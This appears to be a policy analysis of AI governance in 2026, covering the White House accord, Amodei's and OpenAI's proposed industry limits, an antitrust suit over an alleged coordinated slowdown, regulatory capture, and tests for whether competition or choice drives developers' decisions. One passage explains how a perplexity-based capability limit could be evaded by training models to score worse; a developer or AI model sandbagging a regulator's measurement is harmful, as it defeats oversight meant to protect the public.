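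On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a more formal step than the exchange on 12 September. NDTV Profit lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta had not been part of the earlier exchange. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei writes that it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

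The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments. He is right if one careless firm could cause a worldwide disaster, but if the worry is smaller, separate accidents at each company, five firms that keep their promises still prevent most of them.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed industry-wide limits. Both wanted to protect careful developers from less careful rivals, but by different means.

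Amodei wants a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out what it would require of them:

- They would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed third party would test and audit them. If the risk was unacceptable, the authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use.
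- They would admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
- They would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
- They would meet safety standards that rise with a model's capability. The authorities could stop training or deployment if they did not.

Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

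OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *pᵢ* at each of *N* places, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8.

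Perplexity takes little computation to measure and gives a precise number. But developers would have to test their models on the same text and correct for the different ways their models divide text into tokens. A developer that wanted to avoid a limit would also have an incentive to make its model score worse. It could train a model to be worse at predicting ordinary text but still excellent at programming. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without any intent to cheat, because it rewards success at tasks instead of accurate prediction. The regulator would therefore need access to models at an early stage of training, and probably other tests as well.

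| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who would set the limits | Congress and a federal agency | AI developers, by agreeing on shared standards |
| What they would limit | Training and deployment without matching safeguards; use of new models to build better ones | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| Numbers proposed | A wait of 60 to 90 days | None |
| Who would check | Public agencies, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
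| What would happen to a firm that disobeyed | The authorities could block its models | Not specified |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* notes that Amodei's plan is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than those of other large technology companies. It also reports that some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei calls it an early outline and has not yet said which capabilities would trigger which standards. Mint reports that Altman described OpenAI's proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

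Each proposal also suits the company behind it. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and assesses the risks of internal use, so a law requiring both would be easier for it to meet than for rivals that had yet to start. But the law would require a longer waiting period than Anthropic's own, which is only 14 days. OpenAI already uses the measure it proposes and had published the results the week before.

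Amodei's proposal needs a majority in Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. OpenAI's proposal needs the company's competitors to agree on how far their products may advance, and such an agreement may be illegal.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

On 18 September, six days after the executives' messages, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of a subscription, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

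The claim rests on the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. An illegal agreement does not have to be in writing. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) explains that, in the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' messages that day were public acceptance. The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier, according to Eastman's *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026), published on a conservative legal blog. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic had said in June it would bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. That shows Anthropic wanted to discuss a slowdown, but not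 that anyone agreed to one.

American courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Vinson & Elkins, whose analysis Legal 500 summarises, thinks this makes it lawful for developers to test models together or share information about threats. Developers that compare ways of detecting dangerous models can still each decide how fast to build new ones.

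An agreement to slow down is different because each firm would no longer decide for itself whether to do so. Courts have long been hostile to agreements between rivals to produce less, and the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a weak defence for such an agreement.

A safety argument may help the developers' case less than they would like. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers could reply that they would still compete on price and quality, and that the danger is far greater. But their argument for a joint slowdown is close to the engineers', since they too say that competition makes them less careful.

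The developers disagreed about whether they needed antitrust protection. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for one, though OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Both positions make sense if Amodei and Altman had different activities in mind. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, both say companies need no exemption to cooperate on safety, but that doesn't settle whether companies need one to agree on how fast to develop AI.

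Legal 500 points out that in the White House accord, the government invited the companies to regulate themselves together but gave them no immunity. Congress was considering a bill that would more clearly protect cooperation on safety and security.

The court has not decided whether the companies made an illegal agreement. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate its part of the case and move it to arbitration, a private process outside the courts (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate its part (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

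The developers' best defence may be that they kept releasing models and never agreed on a speed. If they had actually slowed down together, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case. Antitrust law therefore discourages the details that would make a pledge to slow down credible, such as a schedule and a penalty for breaking it.

Damages alone would probably not deter the companies. A successful plaintiff can recover three times the loss. If 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 10 percent less to them for a year, they would lose $240 million and could recover $720 million. That is small compared with the $131 billion in cash that Anthropic alone reports. But claims by business customers could be much larger, and a court could also order the companies to stop cooperating.

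Firms can sometimes slow down together without an agreement. American law generally allows a company to watch and respond to its rivals, as long as it decides for itself. Pacing works in a similar way in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. But each firm would have to see what the others were doing, and training runs are mostly secret. An executive who publicly invited rivals to do this might also give plaintiffs new evidence of an agreement.

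### What the firms asked for and what they got

The plaintiffs in San Francisco say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. The developers' critics often do, because they suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

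The developers have asked for different things. Until mid-2026 Anthropic mostly wanted laws on transparency, export controls on chips and data about AI's effect on jobs, measures that Amodei called insufficient. In June it proposed far stricter rules. Qualified third parties would have to test models for four kinds of danger, and a federal agency could block or withdraw a model, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

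OpenAI also published a plan for federal rules, which would have strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for listing obligations without explaining what must be in place for them to work. Inc. Russia reports that in July OpenAI still opposed direct government regulation of models and wanted independent industry organisations to check them.

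The industry has funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

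The firms' record on laws is mixed too. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 safety bill, while Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

| What the developer wanted | Who wanted it | Result by early December 2026 |
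|---|---|---|
| No California safety bill in 2024 | OpenAI, among others | The governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 53 in California | Anthropic | Became law in 2025 |
| No federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 | Anthropic | The Senate removed the ban, by 99 votes to 1 |
| A federal agency that can block dangerous models | Anthropic | Congress has not created one |
| A waiver for safety talks between rivals | Amodei | The accord did not include one |
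| Tighter limits on China's access to chips | Amodei | Bills are before Congress |

The table can't show how much influence the developers had, because other people wanted the same results. When the Senate voted 99 to 1, for example, few senators needed Anthropic to persuade them. But the table does show a difference between preventing rules and obtaining them. Opponents of a federal law need to win over only one chamber of Congress, or a president whose veto Congress can't override. To get a law passed, Anthropic has to persuade both chambers and the president. The lack of federal limits therefore doesn't show that the industry is weak, since part of the industry didn't want limits.

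Trump rejected calls for regulation from Anthropic and OpenAI and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". This counts against the charge that the two companies have captured the federal government. But a company can attempt regulatory capture and fail, so it also helps to look at what the developers asked for.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would let the leading firms write the rules and "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. He also objects that the plan would let officials turn off AI but doesn't specify who would control those officials. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt. A new competitor would become subject to it when it neared the frontier, but by then audits would cost little compared with training.

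Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that complying with it "should not protect AI companies from liability". A company that wanted protection would probably ask for one national rule that replaced all state laws and shielded it from lawsuits, so Amodei's position is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge.

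The argument is harder to dismiss when it concerns rules on open-weight models. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, OpenAI's head of strategic forecasting, Dean Ball, said such models could undermine the leading laboratories' business, according to Inc. Russia. Rules that made open-weight models harder to release would therefore help those laboratories, whatever their reasons for wanting the rules. Altman himself said that some people might be using real dangers, knowingly or not, to argue for giving a few companies control of AI.

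The developers' motives may also have changed as stricter proposals appeared. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Berkowitz suggests that public support for safety may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. A firm that expects some regulation anyway has a reason to propose rules it can accept, even if it also believes the dangers are real.

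The developers partly met Sacks's dare. Anthropic delayed its next training run though no law required it to, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company has adopted anything like the limits it proposes for the whole industry, but both say they need their rivals to be bound too.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a law more likely. Trump could still veto it, as Punto Informatico notes. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers, so the developers would then also need many Republican votes.

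### What the US government can do to a firm

In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump told federal agencies in late February to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a step normally aimed at firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

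Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The dispute gives some support to both views. Anthropic refused a powerful customer and did not visibly suffer, since its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. Its contract with the department was worth at most $200 million, about 1 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The larger danger was that the department's other suppliers would have to stop using Claude in their work for it. But OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department, a clear example of one developer replacing another. Anthropic kept its own models out of uses it objected to, but it could not decide whether the department would have a frontier model. OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits, so Anthropic's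 refusal may still have influenced the terms.

The government used its power more directly with its June order, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So far it has used that power to control who gets a model and what they do with it, and has not tried to slow the race between developers. A single company can do little about the lack of a common rule, but the US government can choose whether to impose one, though fear of China influences that choice. Holders of the constraint view often treat the lack of a rule as fixed.

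### How China limits an American rule

An American law or an agreement among American firms can gain no more time than those firms' lead over developers elsewhere. Amodei accepted this in September, when he wrote that the American lead over authoritarian states, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", will limit how much developers in democracies can slow down. In November he estimated that the lead was rarely more than six to 12 months.

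The proposed waiting period could use up a lead of that size if it applied to successive generations of models. Suppose American firms are six months ahead and must wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next. If each wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, the lead would be gone after two generations. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

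Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead over China. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad, and protect American developers' weights and research secrets. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that American firms would have about twice as much time to use for safety if these measures completely stopped Chinese firms from following American models so closely.

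InfoCom reports that Trump argues for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, whereas Amodei expects export controls to make stricter rules possible. Amodei's plan depends on the controls working. If Chinese developers kept pace despite them, Congress would have to choose between weakening the rules and accepting that China might move ahead.

The controls could also make it harder to get China's cooperation, which would be needed for a slowdown longer than the American lead. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. By November the United States and China had taken the much smaller step of arranging a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help them deal with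 an attack by runaway AI agents, but it doesn't require developers in either country to slow down.

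## How to test which force governs a decision

In February 2026 Anthropic turned down the Defense Department's terms at some risk to its business. The same month it gave up its general promise to pause training, citing its competitors. Competition explains the second decision much better than the first, so an analyst will learn more by examining each decision separately than by asking which force dominates overall.

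In 1987 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein made a similar suggestion about companies in general. Some of their colleagues explained a firm's fate by its managers' choices, while others said the environment eliminated firms that didn't fit it. Hambrick and Finkelstein thought either side could be right, depending on the managers' discretion, meaning the range of actions open to them. They traced discretion to the firm's surroundings, the organisation itself and the manager. For an AI developer, the surroundings include rivals and customers, and the organisation includes the founders' votes and the contracts for computing power. The manager matters because some people see options that others miss. An analyst can use this theory to look for the sources of a firm's freedom, but not to measure how much freedom it has.

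To examine a decision, an analyst can proceed like this:

1. Name the firm, the decision and the date. "Anthropic races" is too broad to test, but "OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026" is narrow enough.
2. Write down what the firm could have done instead, and for how long. A firm that can easily wait six weeks may be unable to wait a year.
3. Name the outcome of interest, such as the safety of the firm's own product or the date when anyone first has the capability.
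4. Write down what each view predicts before looking at what happened.
5. Run the five tests below, using what the managers knew at the time, and keep the answers separate. The tests measure different things, so a total score would mean little.

### Do firms under equal pressure act alike?

Two developers with equally close rivals, the same business model and similar costs should act much alike if competition determines their decisions, whoever runs them. If their leaders determine those decisions instead, the developers should differ in ways that fit what those leaders believe.

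Firms under equal pressure are hard to find. OpenAI is a fair match for Anthropic because both depend on selling AI, while Google and Meta have other income. In the Defense Department dispute, Anthropic refused the department's terms and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours, which suggests the two companies had a choice. But OpenAI negotiated after its rival had refused, and it said its agreement contained similar limits, so the two firms may not have faced the same offer.

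*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked top managers who moved between ordinary companies, to separate each manager's influence from the firm's own habits. Individual managers accounted for a significant part of the differences in how firms invested, financed themselves and organised their work. If a firm's circumstances settled everything, changing the manager should have made little difference. However, a board may hire a manager because it already wants the changes that follow, so some of the manager's apparent influence may be the board's. Nobody could repeat the study for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of firms and founders still run most of them.

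Similar behaviour can also be poor evidence that the race is driving developers. They might release models at the same pace because they copy one another, because they all read the same research, or because several of their leaders once worked together. Different behaviour is equally poor evidence that developers are choosing freely if one firm is short of money and the other isn't.

### Could the firm have borne the cost?

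On the constraint view, a firm would have lost its place among the leaders if it had taken the option it rejected. If the firm could have taken that option and stayed near the front, despite losing some ground, its managers were free to choose.

An invented example shows why the length of the delay matters. A developer has $30 billion in cash and sells $1 billion of services a week, and a new model would raise its sales by 20 percent.

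- If the firm delays the model by six weeks, it forgoes $1.2 billion in sales. If 5 percent of its existing business also goes elsewhere for a year, it loses another $2.6 billion.
- If it delays by a year, it forgoes $10.4 billion. If 30 percent of its existing business goes elsewhere for that year, it loses another $15.6 billion, for a total of $26 billion.

The firm can absorb the first loss, but the second equals most of its cash. In both cases, it loses more from customers who leave than from sales it postpones. Analysts usually know least about the customers who leave, so they should try several guesses and see whether the answer changes.

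The estimate will be too high if the firm lacked the computing power to serve more customers anyway, or if the delay prevented an expensive accident. It will be too low if the firm falls behind in using AI to build its next model.

A firm's recent decision to take on new costs needs its own test. If a developer signed a large computing contract in May, it may be unable to wait in November. The analyst can record that competition and the contract limited the November decision, then run the tests again on the decision to sign the contract.

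A firm may also refuse to accept a loss it could easily bear. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader races to avoid losing 1.5 percent of its expected profits. Competition influences that decision, but the firm's managers could have decided otherwise.

### Would a rival have filled the gap?

If the leader pauses for *d* weeks and the next firm is *L* weeks behind, the pause delays the frontier by the smaller of *d* and *L*. For example, a six-week pause by a firm with a two-week lead delays a new capability by two weeks. If every firm within 26 weeks of the front pauses for 26 weeks, the capability arrives 26 weeks late.

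This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Rivals neither speed up nor slow down in response.
- A pause delays the firm by its full length, so the firm can't make up the time afterwards.
- All the firms are working towards the same capability, and one firm's version is as good as another's.
- The analyst knows the lead, including any models the firms haven't released.

An analyst can relax the first assumption by adding *r*, the number of weeks the next firm's date moves in response. It is positive if that firm arrives later and negative if it arrives earlier. The delay is then the smaller of *d* and *L* + *r*. The numbers in the table are invented.

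| Who pauses | Length of pause | Lead over the next firm that carries on | How that firm responds | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 1 week | 2 weeks | No change | 1 week |
| The leader | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | No change | 2 weeks |
| The leader | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | Arrives 3 weeks later | 5 weeks |
| The leader | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | Arrives 1 week earlier | 1 week |
| Every firm less than 15 weeks behind | 26 weeks | 15 weeks | No change | 15 weeks |
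| Every firm within 26 weeks of the front | 26 weeks | More than 26 weeks | No change | 26 weeks |

If the rival hurried by three weeks instead of one, the capability would arrive a week sooner than if the leader had never paused.

Putting the leader's average lead into the formula can overstate the delay from a pause. Suppose the true lead is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 10 weeks, which averages four. A six-week pause would then cause a delay of 0, 2 or 6 weeks, or about 2.7 on average. The formula gives four weeks because the average lead counts all 10 weeks of the longest lead, although a six-week pause can't cause more than six weeks of delay.

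Pausing also uses up the leader's lead. If a developer is two weeks ahead and pauses for six weeks, it ends up four weeks behind, and pausing alone again would delay nothing until it had caught up.

If the race constrains developers, a pause by one firm should cause a delay much shorter than the pause itself. If the delay is nearly as long as the pause, the firm had real influence over the date. Sometimes another outcome matters more than the date, as the terms of use did in the Defense Department dispute.

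A rival's launch date is a poor guide to when it had the capability, since developers use models internally before they sell them. Overall scores can also mislead, because two models may be a point apart on an index while only one is exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

### Does the firm back and obey a common rule?

If a developer races only because its rivals do, we would expect it to welcome a rule that slows them all, and to obey it, since it would no longer lose its position by doing so. We would expect a developer whose leaders want to race to oppose the rule or look for ways around it.

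General support for regulation is weak evidence, especially when no law is likely to pass. A firm's support for a specific rule that would have changed the decision under examination is stronger evidence, and stronger still if the rule would burden the firm more than its rivals. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research partly meets this standard, since Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. Support for a rule that would keep every firm in its present position is weaker evidence when it comes from the firm in first place.

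Opposition to a rule can also mislead. A firm may reject a badly written rule and still want a better one. Or the firms in an industry may collectively prefer to race, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model when they think the danger is low. Such firms oppose the rule because they want to race, so their opposition counts against the constraint view.

Whether a developer follows a rule depends partly on whether the rule is voluntary or binding. In Gan's model, laboratories would not keep a voluntary promise to go slowly, because each would gain by speeding up again. A developer that breaks such a promise may therefore be responding to competition, but competition is a much weaker excuse for breaking a rule that actually binds its rivals too.

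The rule also has to concern the decision being tested. In Gan's example, three laboratories must each raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power but may still choose their own speed. They comply, but they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4 percent. A company's compliance with safety audits, such as those in the White House accord, is therefore little evidence that it would accept a limit on speed.

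### Does caution grow when the lead grows?

If close rivals keep a firm from being careful, the firm should become more careful when it pulls ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, the leading firm can take precautions in proportion to its lead. If the firm's leaders instead set its pace by their own beliefs, its caution should follow those beliefs and change little with its lead.

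An analyst can compare how cautious the same firm was when its lead was long and when it was short. Possible measures of caution include the weeks of testing before a release and the share of computing power that goes to safety. The analyst should measure the lead as it stood before the firm decided, because waiting shortens it. Otherwise a cautious firm will appear to have been close to its rivals all along.

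The main difficulty is that a developer's lead and the danger of its models often grow together. A model far ahead of its rivals may also be the first that can do serious harm, so its developer may hold it back for that reason alone. Either the lead or the danger could explain Anthropic's treatment of Mythos. A firm far behind can look relaxed about safety just because its models can't do much damage.

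Anthropic's later delay is easier to interpret. In October the company disclosed that it had postponed its next pretraining run, and late that month its best public model was only one point ahead of OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis's index. If its real lead was also that narrow, Anthropic became more cautious without a comfortable margin, which is some evidence that choice, rather than competition, governed the decision. That evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model.

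### What managers did when investors could not remove them

Economists have studied managers' freedom by looking at what happened when state laws protected them from hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws, which typically made a large new shareholder wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Buyers often relied on such sales to repay their loans, so the laws made takeovers harder and gave managers less reason to fear for their jobs if profits fell.

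In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used the fact that these laws apply where a company is legally registered, wherever its factories are. They could compare two factories in New York, for example, one owned by a company registered in Delaware and the other by one registered in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection, while both factories faced much the same local economy.

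Wages in the protected companies' factories rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, so their size didn't change noticeably. Productivity and profitability fell. The results were consistent with managers wanting to avoid difficult decisions, not with the empire building that Bertrand and Mullainathan had looked for. They called this the "quiet life", after the economist John Hicks's 1935 remark that a quiet life is the best of all monopoly profits.

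In *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?* (2010), Giroud and Mueller examined whether competition limits this freedom. They sorted industries by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is higher in more concentrated industries. After the laws passed, firms' yearly profit as a share of their assets fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The drop was 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and only 0.1 in the least concentrated fifth. Wages and overheads rose only in industries with little competition. Investors seem to have expected the difference, because share prices in concentrated industries fell by about half a percent around the first newspaper reports of the laws, while those in competitive industries barely moved.

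These findings suggest that a manager can be protected from investors and still have little freedom if rivals are strong. Anthropic's founders are in a similar position, since their special share lets them outvote public investors on general matters. If the findings apply to Anthropic, that control would let the founders slow down only as much as competition from OpenAI and Google allowed.

The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration, could badly understate the competition in frontier AI. The market would probably count as concentrated on this index because a few firms receive most of the revenue, but customers can move much of their spending between firms within weeks.

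Giroud and Mueller also measured freedom by looking for lower profits and higher costs. An AI developer that spent heavily on safety would have lower profits too, and you couldn't tell from its accounts alone whether its managers were principled or lazy. Founders who started a company for a declared purpose are also unlikely to want a quiet life. They might use their freedom to spend more on safety, or to race harder than their investors would like.

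Later research has also made the findings of the takeover studies less certain. Companies can use a "poison pill", which gives all shareholders except the hostile buyer rights to new shares and so makes a takeover extremely expensive. If the pill already kept buyers away, a state takeover law might have changed very little. *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) reexamined nine earlier studies, and their conclusions changed substantially once it took account of other takeover laws, companies' own defences and court decisions.

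The states passed their antitakeover laws in different years, which can make the usual statistical method give false results. Baker (2023) used newer methods in the draft paper *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* and found scant evidence that the laws had consistent effects on companies. Karpoff and Wittry still think the laws gave some protection. If Baker is right, the near-zero effect in competitive industries is unsurprising and reveals little about competition. Giroud and Mueller's conclusion therefore depends on the effect they found in concentrated industries, and Baker's general criticism gives reason for caution about that effect.

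The design may be more useful than the results. It requires a change that affects the pressure on one firm but not on a similar one. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 is a possible example, because OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027. If Anthropic shortened its testing periods after November while OpenAI kept its own the same, pressure from public investors would be a plausible explanation. With only two firms, though, the change might have many other causes.

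### The tests applied to Anthropic's policy change

People disagree about how much changed when Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause in February 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", though the old text already allowed an exception for careless rivals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees with another writer that Anthropic had "stopped pretending" to have points at which it would pause alone. If that is right, the company changed its words more than its plans, and there is less of a change to attribute to competition.

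Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and used the exception if it ever needed to. It could also have defined its stricter safety levels, which it had left mostly blank, in a way that was easy to meet. It says it rejected this second option because it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

The comparison with similar firms is inconclusive. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow down alone, but Google has far more income from other businesses, so their agreement may reflect a shared belief more than equal pressure. Comparing Anthropic with its own past is a little more helpful. The company kept the promise for 29 months, and for much of that time the leading public model changed about every seven weeks, so fierce competition alone can't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise in February.

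The cost test suggests that choice, rather than the race, governed the decision, at least that month. Anthropic had met its existing standards at reasonable cost, and by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Keeping the promise would have become difficult only when a model required safeguards that Anthropic couldn't provide. If Anthropic had then paused until it could keep out the best state hackers on its own, the pause might have lasted years, and it could hardly have remained a leading developer. Such a model may have been closer than outsiders knew, because Anthropic was already holding Mythos back in February.

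Anthropic's difficulty in telling whether a model had crossed a threshold fits neither view neatly. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial to judge the danger from biological weapons, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies end. A firm without rivals would have the same scientific problem but could wait for the results before building the next model, so competition makes the problem worse.

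The replacement test favours the constraint view. Suppose the old policy had required Anthropic to pause for 52 weeks when it was 12 weeks ahead. The 12-week lead is a guess based on Amodei's later mention of a lead of several months. The capability would have arrived 12 weeks late, from a rival, and Anthropic would have ended up 40 weeks behind. On Epoch AI's index of public models, Anthropic had no lead in February, in which case its pause would not have delayed the capability.

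The policy also claims that careful developers who paused alone "would lose their ability to do safety research". That is probably too strong. A company 40 weeks behind could still study its own models, though they would be weaker than the most dangerous ones. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

Anthropic's support for common rules also favours the constraint view. In its February policy, Anthropic said that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is adequate. It also set a goal of publishing plans for a "regulatory ladder" of rules that become stricter as the risks grow. Later in the year it backed legislation that could block its own models. But supporting such rules is only half of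 the test, and Congress has passed no such law for Anthropic to obey. Anthropic also thought in February that the political climate was hostile to regulation, so it risked little by recommending rules.

The lead test gives mixed results. Anthropic's new policy is to promise delay only when it has a significant lead, as the constraint view predicts. Yet Anthropic seems to have had such a lead when it weakened its general promise. In the same months, it cautiously kept Mythos from general release, so an analyst who looked only at the weakened policy would reach the wrong conclusion about that decision.

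The cost and replacement tests disagree mainly because they concern different dates. In February, Anthropic could keep its promise without serious harm to itself, and no rival had forced it to choose. But it expected that carrying out the promise later would mean losing its position while gaining the world little time. Competition can therefore explain why Anthropic wanted to be free of the promise, but the decision to drop it then, before a real conflict arose, looks like Anthropic's own. Internal documents showing that a pause was only weeks away would make the constraint view more plausible.

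### Common errors

A company's actions, and statements that could bring legal trouble if false, are better evidence of what drove a decision than a chief executive's account of the pressure, which analysts often accept. Semafor relays one Anthropic executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That may be true, but it is also a convenient thing to say when giving up a promise. Claims of sacrifice need the same scrutiny, including Amodei's statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

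Executives may also mix compulsion with preference in one sentence. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals. If the other two would have been enough for him to continue, competition did not decide the matter, even if it was real. It helps to ask any executive who blames the race what the company would do if its rivals disappeared.

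Another common mistake is to assume that a richer firm has more freedom to choose. A firm with $100 billion in cash and $400 billion in payments due over the next few years may have less freedom than a firm with $10 billion in cash and few obligations.

An analyst can also easily mistake a promise for an action. New versions of Anthropic's policy took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May 2026, so an analyst should record which version applied on the day of a decision and then check what the company did.

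Finally, good results after a delay don't prove that the delay was safe for the firm. Its managers may have taken a serious risk and been lucky.
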